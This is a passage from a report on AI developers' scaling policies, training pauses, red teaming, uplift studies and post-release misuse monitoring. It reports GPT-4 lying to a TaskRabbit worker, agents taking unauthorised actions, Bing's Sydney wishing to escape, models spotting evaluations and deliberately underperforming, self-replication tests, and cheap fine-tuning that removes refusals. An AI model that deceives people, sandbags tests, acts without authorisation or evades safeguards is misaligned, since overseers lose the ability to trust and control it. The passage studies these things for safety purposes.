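With that buffer, OpenAI could have missed one alarm and been no worse off than Anthropic was when everything worked. Without a buffer, frequent testing only limits how far a model can go past the feared level before the next test. If the alarm is set at that level, a model just below it at one test can have nearly twice the effective compute by the next.

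OpenAI had partial substitutes for a buffer. A model would normally be rated medium before it was rated high, which gave some notice. OpenAI also promised to act on forecasts. In one of its example scenarios, staff find a much more effective way of prompting and project that a new model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI would then hold back the model's training until it had safeguards that reduced the risk to high or below. Anthropic's forecasts had no such effect. OpenAI's approach was better as written, but it depended on someone making a good forecast, and the framework described pausing as a "last resort".

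### What Anthropic would do after an alarm

Anthropic's required response to an alarm, which was not automatically a pause, depended on whether its protections were ready and on what it found when it examined the model more closely.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The containment measures for the next level are ready | Switch them on and continue training |
| The measures are not ready | Pause training and analyse how dangerous the model is |
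| The analysis finds that the test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level | Design new tests, update the policy, then resume training |
| The model is close to the next level | Stay paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights immediately, consider deleting them, then find out what went wrong and revise the policy |
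| A released model turns out to be more capable than the tests had shown | Stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

Under these rules, a company that builds its protections early never has to stop training, which gives companies a reason to prepare. Training can also resume before the deployment safeguards are ready, because only containment matters for a model that nobody is using yet.

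The option to redesign the test is the easiest to abuse. Anthropic needed something like it, because a badly designed test could otherwise halt training for no reason. But the people judging whether the test was too cautious would have an incentive to say it was, because their training run would be stalled. Anthropic reduced this risk somewhat by requiring confirmation that the model was not close to the next level, and board approval for the policy change.

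If a model had already passed the next level, the chief executive and the head of information security would meet immediately to decide whether it was dangerous enough to delete. Deletion would destroy a model that had been enormously expensive to train, and it would not help if someone had already copied the weights. Anthropic expected that the buffer would mean it rarely had to withdraw a released model completely, but this depended on the guess behind the number six being right.

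### Paying for a pause

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. Customers would keep access to the models they already had, so most of the company's income could continue while it worked on security. This was a sensible promise, since a company can't credibly threaten to pause for longer than its money would last. However, Anthropic did not say how much money it would set aside or how long a pause it should be able to survive.

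If Anthropic paused at 5C, it could not stop another company from carrying on to 10C with weaker security, and the world might be no safer. The pause would still have some value because thieves would have one fewer dangerous model to steal. But the burden would fall entirely on the company that paused, and the argument inside it for starting again would grow stronger as the pause went on.

The October 2024 revision explicitly allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2023, it had allowed such a change only in an extreme emergency.

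### The revision of October 2024

Anthropic admitted to procedural lapses in the policy's first year, and the revision made the schedule easier to follow. The company kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval for accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

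This is a fair reason, but the original calculation would not have held with the longer interval. At the rate of improvement Anthropic estimated in the same revision, six months of better techniques are equivalent to a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3). A model at 4C would then perform like one at 6.9C, which is above the danger level in the original calculation.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. Instead, it would informally estimate how much further training and better techniques might improve a model's results before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase.

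Anthropic was honest to give up a number that nobody could justify, but the number had let outsiders work out from the 2023 policy that one missed alarm was too many. They could not check an informal estimate in the same way.

Another change was an improvement because it made missing or ambiguous evidence a reason for caution. In 2023, a model had to reach a set score before anything happened. From 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else treat it as having crossed it. Anthropic aimed to complete the tests and make this decision within about a month.

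The rule on pausing also became more precise. If a finished model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company could train another model until its effective compute matched that of the finished one, and would then have to stop until the security was in place. Meanwhile, it would protect the finished model with equally strong temporary measures, such as storing the weights on an isolated network, or delete the weights if it couldn't. Anthropic dropped its promise about finances and said only that it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses.

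### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

The third version of the policy, in February 2026, replaced the original commitment to pause with promises that depend partly on competitors. According to Fudan University's summary of a report Anthropic published that year, the company still called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown or pause, but argued that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic said the leading companies would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

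Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after its AI agents took unauthorised actions in three incidents. The company also paused some tests of hacking ability. Like OpenAI's two-week pause, this one followed things the models had already done, whereas a schedule of tests is supposed to catch the danger earlier.

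### The delays announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced another delay. Headlines described it differently, partly because the essay announcing it covered several decisions. Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* is about training. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January.

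| What Anthropic did in 2026 | Kind of delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped some reinforcement learning for several weeks | Partial training pause | Incidents involving its agents |
| Held back the general release of new frontier models | Delayed release | Its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough |
| Limited staff use of a frontier model | Delayed internal use | It wanted more testing and better monitoring |
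| Put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Delayed start of training | It wanted better security for the weights, and better alignment |

Alignment here means how reliably a model acts as people intend.

Delaying a release keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but someone can still steal the weights, and the model can cause harm inside the company if staff keep using it. Stopping a training run prevents the model from becoming more capable, but the partly trained version still needs protection. Delaying the start of a run leaves no new model to steal, and the company can use its computers for other work in the meantime, so this is probably the cheapest way to hold back training.

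The delay to pretraining was quite close to the original 2023 idea of having security in place before training a more dangerous model. The trigger was different, because Anthropic decided for itself that the next generation needed a higher standard than it had met, and the passage mentions no threshold or test result. Anthropic could therefore also end the delay at its own discretion. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company acted without any security incident and would wait longer if necessary.

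Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Some evidence suggests that the company was making a real change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected heavy losses.

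Anthropic also began experimenting with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve its successors. Its chief executive thought a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days might eventually be appropriate for significantly more powerful models. The wait addresses a danger that testing at fixed increases in compute is poorly suited to, because a model that speeds up research can shorten the time between tests.

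In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted the government to set the pace for the whole industry. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that one option Amodei proposed was to block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. This would essentially make Anthropic's 2023 rule binding on its competitors too.

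A law of this kind would deal with American rivals but not Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right about the time needed, a six-week delay is useful mainly as practice.

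## How models were evaluated and red-teamed

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote down how often they would test their models, but frequent testing is of little use if the tests are poor. In 2023 the main tests ranged from biosecurity experts probing models on one subject over six months to thousands of visitors testing them at a hacking conference. People called nearly all of these tests "red teaming", although they measured quite different things.

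### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so a developer can compare its model's score with those of other models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports benchmark results for Meta's successor to LLaMA. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the largest model's share of toxic answers fell from 24.6% to 0.01% after Meta fine-tuned it as a chatbot. Such a test costs little to run and is easy to repeat, but it covers only what its designers thought to ask. It also loses its value if the answers leak into the training data, as may have happened with ExploitBench.

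A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a particular harm. The testers work out what someone would have to do to cause it, turn those steps into tasks, and see whether the model can complete them. Google DeepMind, for example, was developing a game called "Make-me-say" to measure manipulation. The model has to get its conversation partner, who doesn't know about the game, to say a particular word.

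Red teamers look for anything that makes the model fail, and they change their approach as they learn instead of following a fixed set of questions. This is the best way to find unexpected problems, but the number of failures they report depends on who they are and how long they look.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed list of questions | A score | Everything missing from the list |
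| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Tasks leading to a particular harm, and a model with suitable tools | A judgment on whether the model can do the tasks | Whether better prompts, tools or training would change the answer |
| Red teaming | People, time and freedom to experiment | Examples of failures | How many failures nobody found |

In practice, capability evaluation and red-teaming overlapped. OpenAI counted the Alignment Research Center's capability tests as part of its "expert red teaming". Anthropic used the same term for a project that largely measured what its model knew about biology. The difference matters most when a model refuses a request. A red team testing the finished product counts a refusal as a success for the safeguards, but someone measuring capabilities learns nothing from it about what the model could have answered.

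### From a test result to a decision

In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, 21 researchers from the leading companies, universities and non-profits described what a developer should do with such results. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, wanted developers to find out both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it tended to behave in ways that would. They called tests of the model's tendencies alignment evaluations. Their list of dangerous capabilities had nine entries:

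- cyberattacks
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
- building AI systems
- situational awareness, such as telling a test from real use
- self-proliferation, meaning that the model escapes, earns money and runs copies of itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was badly aligned. Good behaviour in tests would not change this classification, because alignment is harder to test than ability. For example, a model's answer that it has no objection to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

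The results would then feed into four decisions:

- **Training:** delay or pause the run, find out where the ability came from, and change the training method or train a weaker model.
- **Release:** withhold the model or restrict its use, and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates.
- **Security:** isolate the model, limit its tools and network access, and watch what it does.
- **Reporting:** tell other developers, auditors or regulators about worrying results.

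Shevlane and colleagues wanted three groups to test models. The developer's staff know the model best and have the deepest access, outside researchers can explore questions the staff have missed, and independent auditors can judge whether a release is safe. They suggested a minimum testing period before release, including a minimum time for the outsiders.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommended stopping a training run if results were "sufficiently concerning", but left others to decide how bad a result had to be. Companies tried to fill this gap with capability thresholds, but only after GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 had been released.

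### GPT-4 and its expert testers

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. They worked with an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and later with versions that had some of the safeguards OpenAI was developing. They had found it hard to get useful behaviour out of the raw pretrained model, so they mainly used these versions instead.

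OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 in rounds. It guessed which areas were riskiest, had experts test them, added safeguards and tested again. The experts' findings also helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build, so that it could check later versions without bringing the experts back. On 10 March, four days before the release, OpenAI's own staff red-teamed the launch version.

The experts on weapons tried the same questions on GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. It did this mostly by finding obscure public information and explaining it simply, which OpenAI thought would help people without scientific training the most. But GPT-4's answers were often too vague or impractical to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI did not report how many questions the experts asked or the average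 time saved, and the experts did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this kind of research.

In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them. It was better at writing convincing messages to trick people, provided that the user already knew something about the target. One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature and chemical catalogues, and used them together to find and buy a substitute for a leukaemia drug. This example was harmless, but the same approach could have found alternatives to dangerous compounds, a risk that testing the model without the tools would have missed.

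OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise had weaknesses and was not comprehensive. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience, so they probably looked hardest for the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. The experts also had no say in the outcome. In the acknowledgements of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI thanked them by name and added that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans to release the model.

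### ARC's tests of autonomy

GPT-4 only produces text, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to build a simple program around the model to test its autonomy. The program ran any code GPT-4 wrote, returned the results, let it reason in writing before acting, and let it delegate parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

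ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate by itself, splitting the question into smaller tasks such as setting up another language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person, and hiring someone for a small job. GPT-4 failed at the overall goal, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

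Many people took this as a sign that GPT-4 had planned the whole deception. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws on ARC's fuller account to correct this impression. The researchers had given GPT-4 the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring a worker. The episode is still good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie that suited the conversation, but weak evidence that it could have come up with the scheme or carried it out by itself.

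ARC had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them. It did not have the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both relevant to the tasks. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment about the released model would require ARC to fine-tune and test that version itself, but it launched GPT-4 without waiting for this.

Later in the year, ARC's evaluation team published a longer study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023). The team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. It overrode the models' refusals, so a failure was more likely to reflect a lack of ability. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, although they made some progress on harder ones. The team thought casual users were very unlikely to get these versions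 close to full autonomy without fine-tuning. But it found that the quality of the prompts and surrounding software made a large difference, and it did not think the results could rule out dangerous autonomy in the near future. The team, now called METR, said on an early version of its website that it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model.

### Anthropic's biology project and uplift studies

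Anthropic had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours over six months red-teaming its model, a project it described in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023). The experts first defined which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. This was a sensible start, because one alarming answer does little harm if an attacker needs a long series of correct ones.

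The experts used a private connection without the monitoring on Anthropic's public products, and had time to learn how to get around the model's refusals. They found that the model rarely gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers in most areas, but did so more often in some. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought the effect on a real attacker was probably small but growing quickly, and that serious risks could arrive in two to three years. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's answers reduced the danger, and it did both for its public model.

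Anthropic had good reason to keep the details secret, since a list of the model's most useful answers would help an attacker, but the secrecy meant outsiders could not judge whether the experts' standard for a dangerous answer was reasonable. Anthropic also had not yet measured how much the model would help someone compared with a search engine, an experiment it called very important to run repeatedly.

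In a human uplift study, researchers recruit people with similar skills and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and internet access, but only one can use the model. Graders who don't know which group each person was in then mark the results, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. Access to the model adds almost nothing if beginners with a search engine get 78%, but it may add a great deal if they get 30%. Even then, the score shows only that the model has the knowledge. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer that ruins the plan. A trial captures these problems because it measures what people achieve with the model.

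Uplift studies need many participants if success is rare. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431 people.

The number 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The brackets contain the random variation in the two groups, and 0.05 is the difference between the groups. A trial with 40 people in each group could easily miss the effect. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by grading each plan on a scale, which gives more information than pass or fail. But a better written plan may not mean a better chance of success in a laboratory.

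*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published by OpenAI in January 2024, tested whether GPT-4 helped people complete tasks involved in creating a biological threat. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse their questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Each comparison was between groups of about 25 people, so the results are consistent with either no effect or a modest one.

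*Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small study that Anthropic ran with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Novices who used the model did somewhat better than those who didn't, but even the best plan from a participant who used it contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. This suggested that the model provided some uplift but did not pose a practical threat, though that conclusion applied only to the model and the people in the study. Anthropic's later laboratory trial showed that a larger study would not necessarily have settled the question.

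### Meta's red teams

Meta used more than 350 people to test Llama 2, including employees, contractors and outside specialists. They tested areas such as crime, privacy, sexual content and unqualified medical advice, as well as ways of tricking the model. Separate tests covered nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta described the findings from these as "marginal" and said it had dealt with them, but gave no details of the tests.

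"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" measured a model's weakness by the number of prompts each tester found per hour that produced an unacceptable answer. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing. Each new version also resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous round.

The improvement was probably real, but part of it is hard to interpret. Meta trained the model on what the testers had found, so it became better at resisting the kinds of attack they knew. The same testers may also have run short of ideas. And 0.45 bad answers per person per hour is not especially low for a popular product, since 350 people working at that rate would still find about 157 in an hour.

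Meta also had raters judge the model's responses to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three raters scored each response on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules. Llama 2's chat models matched or outperformed the competing models Meta tested, but the company cautioned that its choice of prompts and the raters' standards affected the results. One competitor, Falcon, looked safe partly because it usually answered in a sentence or two, which made its responses less likely to be harmful but also less helpful.

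These tests checked whether the chat version would answer, which was the wrong thing to measure for some users. Meta released the weights, including those of the pretrained models that had not gone through safety training, so someone who wanted a model without refusals could start with one of those.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, members of the public tested eight language models at an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described the event for the White House as the first public assessment of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations,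 or roughly eight each.

Participants chose from 21 challenges on subjects such as security, bias and misinformation. They succeeded in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). Difficulty varied greatly by task. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported success rates of 76% for getting models to produce faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These rates are shares of the attempts submitted for judging, so they are not comparable with the 15.5%, which is a share of all conversations.

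The organisers found that successful attempts were often hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People got false or forbidden answers by asking for a story or by confidently stating something untrue. A company cannot simply block requests like these, and a user might mislead a model in the same way by accident.

The exercise was much less useful for comparing companies. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, according to which the data did not show which company had produced each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete products with extra filters. The 15.5% is therefore an average over very different systems, and is almost no help in judging how safe any one of them was. Amateurs with a few attempts each were also unlikely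 to discover whether a model could help design a weapon.

### Why a clean result proved little

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use the ability once, but a failed attempt does not prove that the ability is missing, because a better prompt or another tool might have worked. Testers therefore have to make a serious effort at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. ARC's failure to get GPT-4 to replicate itself was evidence about what GPT-4 could do with ARC's software in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about what a determined group could build around the same model a year later.

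Refusals make the problem worse, because they hide abilities and are easy to remove. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a tiny amount of further training, costing less than a dollar, undid most of the refusal training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for customers, so the weakness was not confined to models with public weights. Even harmless training data weakened the safeguards to some extent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explicitly left out custom fine-tuning and the model's ability to interpret images.

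Testing time was also short. If each of OpenAI's 50 experts had spent 100 hours on GPT-4 (an invented and probably generous figure), the total would have been 5,000 hours. A million users would reach that total after 18 seconds each. An expert's hour of testing was worth much more than an average user's hour, but attackers can also be experts, and they can keep working after the release.

A time limit affects what testers look for as well as how much they find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Claude 2 and the one at DEF CON. Testers recruited from the public or from online job platforms tended to concentrate on areas where harmful answers were easy to get. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, some testers with a time limit kept returning to the same risk for this reason. Risks that were harder to elicit,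 and possibly more serious, could go untested.

More testers would not necessarily have solved this, because they might all have looked in the same places. If a model had given no bad answers to Meta's 2,000 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (3 ÷ 2,000). With a million such prompts a day, that would mean up to 1,500 failures. The test would support no estimate for prompts in another style or language. Meta's red teams used prompts in several languages but looked only at answers in English.

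There was no agreed standard for what counted as passing a test, however thorough the test was. None of the developers in these cases had said publicly which result would have stopped the release. Meta reported a fall from 1.8 to 0.45, but had no agreed standard for judging whether 0.45 was good enough. Feffer and colleagues found that the purpose of red teaming was often vague, and that exercises differed in which version of the model people tested, what they could do with it and what happened to the findings. They thought that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

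This criticism of the claims made for red teaming is fair, but it is too harsh if applied to the work itself, which can improve a model even if it is not a good way to certify one. Meta's testers found weaknesses that the company then repaired, and Anthropic's biologists persuaded it to add filters.

### What had improved by 2026

Developers widened the range of people who red-teamed their models and the subjects they tested. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. The organisers of that year's public exercise at DEF CON put more emphasis on process and rigour. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this a step in the right direction.

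Capability tests also became more systematic. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, reasoning about themselves, and knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These tests covered much of Shevlane and colleagues' list. OpenAI's pre-mitigation ratings were for models without safeguards, so refusals did not hide what the models could do.

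Better tests did not always settle whether models posed the danger that ARC was looking for in 2023. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites a finding that 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves, but that result depends heavily on the task. It is much easier for a system to copy files and start a second instance of itself on a machine the testers have provided than to steal its own weights, pay for servers and avoid shutdown. The paper also points out that most capability tests still examine one ability at a time in researcher-designed situations.

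External evaluators' access to models improved less than the tests did. For OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before the model was finished. ARC had faced the same limitation with GPT-4 two years earlier.

The most serious new difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023, when the concern was mostly theoretical, that a model with this ability could behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured the ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues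 reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that this had made testing before release less reliable.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and Meinke and colleagues showed that some models would deliberately do worse. In one experiment, models took an arithmetic test after coming across a document which said that their developers would remove some of their abilities if they scored highly. Several models then got more answers wrong. The researchers had set up the situation to invite this behaviour, so the experiment does not show how often models would do it unprompted, but it does show that a low score can have a cause other than low ability.

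The possible remedies are to fine-tune the model to perform at its best, to study its internal workings as well as its answers, and to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. Fine-tuning can draw out a hidden ability, but it reveals less about how the original model would choose to behave. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are still imperfect. A realistic test of a dangerous ability, with the safeguards removed and the model connected to real tools, can cause the harm it is meant to detect, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation.

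## Release, misuse monitoring and the security of model weights

Tests before release could not show that a model was safe, so developers also had to be able to notice problems after release and respond to them. How much they could do depended mostly on who held the weights.

### What each kind of release allows

| Who has the model | What the developer can see | Can it fix or restrict the model? | Can it withdraw the model? |
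|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it keeps logs | Yes | Yes |
| Invited testers or people on a waitlist | All use, by people it can identify | Yes | Yes, and few people lose anything |
| The public, through the developer's app | All conversations | Yes | Yes, but users lose the service |
| Other companies, whose products send requests to its servers | The requests, but rarely what happens to the answers | Yes, though a change may break their products | Yes, but their products stop working |
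| Selected researchers, who receive the weights | Only what they report | It can offer a new version | Only if every recipient cooperates |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Almost nothing | It can offer a new version | No |

The first row depends on the logs. Nobody was monitoring the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

In a staged release, a developer gives access to one group at a time and learns from each before admitting the next. Suppose a chatbot does something alarming in one conversation out of 10,000 (an invented figure). The company needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Fifty testers who each hold 20 conversations a day would take a month to reach that number. If 100,000 people on a waitlist each hold one conversation a day, they will reach it in about seven hours, and they will ask things that no tester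 thought of. But someone still has to recognise the behaviour as a problem and report it.

### Bing's first week

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its staff and OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-4 without safeguards in the late summer of 2022, and Microsoft later ran several rounds on the chatbot itself. Microsoft also developed a partly automatic test. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a second chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations. Staff refined GPT-4's instructions until its labels mostly agreed with those of human reviewers.

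Microsoft admitted people to its search chatbot from a waitlist and made them sign in, so that it could act against anyone who broke its rules. Within days, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him. It also wrote that its real name was Sydney and that it wanted to escape the search engine, as Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Fortune (2023) also reported more ordinary failures, such as wrong answers to basic questions about the current year.

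Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the strange behaviour to chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that most users would never run into this. It then limited everyone to five exchanges per chat and 50 a day, a change announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. About 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, which would still be 10,000 out of every million.

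Microsoft's limit on chat length was crude, since it also ended long chats that were going well, and it did not fix the model's underlying tendency to go wrong in long chats. But it took effect for every user at once, with nothing to install. Microsoft could not have done this if people had been running their own copies of the model.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is hard to accept, because a tester can type 15 questions without a public launch. Users had also complained earlier. On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did say Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had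 begun testing in India in late 2020. A researcher who found the post said the Microsoft representative answering it had no idea what was going on.

The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months trying to fix responses of this kind. Bing is a good example of a problem that surfaced in public use, but Microsoft had at least some warning of it and launched a version that still behaved this way.

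### Safeguards on a hosted model

Developers had several layers of protection for models on their own servers. They banned certain uses in a usage policy, trained the model to refuse many forbidden requests, and ran classifiers on users' prompts and the model's answers. Microsoft could use its classifiers to block an answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. It also gave Bing standing instructions, known as a metaprompt, with each question.

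Anthropic required a usage policy, refusal training and classifiers for ASL-2 models such as Claude 2. The classifiers covered its chat service, its API and the partners that distributed Claude. If Anthropic offered customers automated fine-tuning, it would filter their training data and check that the model still behaved safely, because fine-tuning can undo refusal training.

Because misuse is rare, classifiers are harder to rely on than their accuracy suggests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people hold 10 million conversations a day and 100 of these are serious attempts to cause harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 42 people working full time. The developer could block every flagged conversation automatically,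 but this would stop about 10,000 harmless ones a day. Or it could look for accounts that set off alarms repeatedly, which takes longer but gives reviewers more evidence.

For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised to look for catastrophic misuse by users or customers, and to involve the police or national security agencies in the most serious cases. It would keep all model inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It would also apply the same monitoring to its own staff and to the model's actions during training. Anthropic might give a few vetted researchers access to a dangerous ability they needed for legitimate work, such as biology that could help cure cancer.

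Anthropic suggested a deadline for fixing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. If a new jailbreak could enable a catastrophe, the company might fix it within half the time someone would realistically need to cause one, or 15 days for a 30-day plot. But the 15 days begin when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak, so an attacker who had started using it 20 days earlier would finish five days before the deadline.

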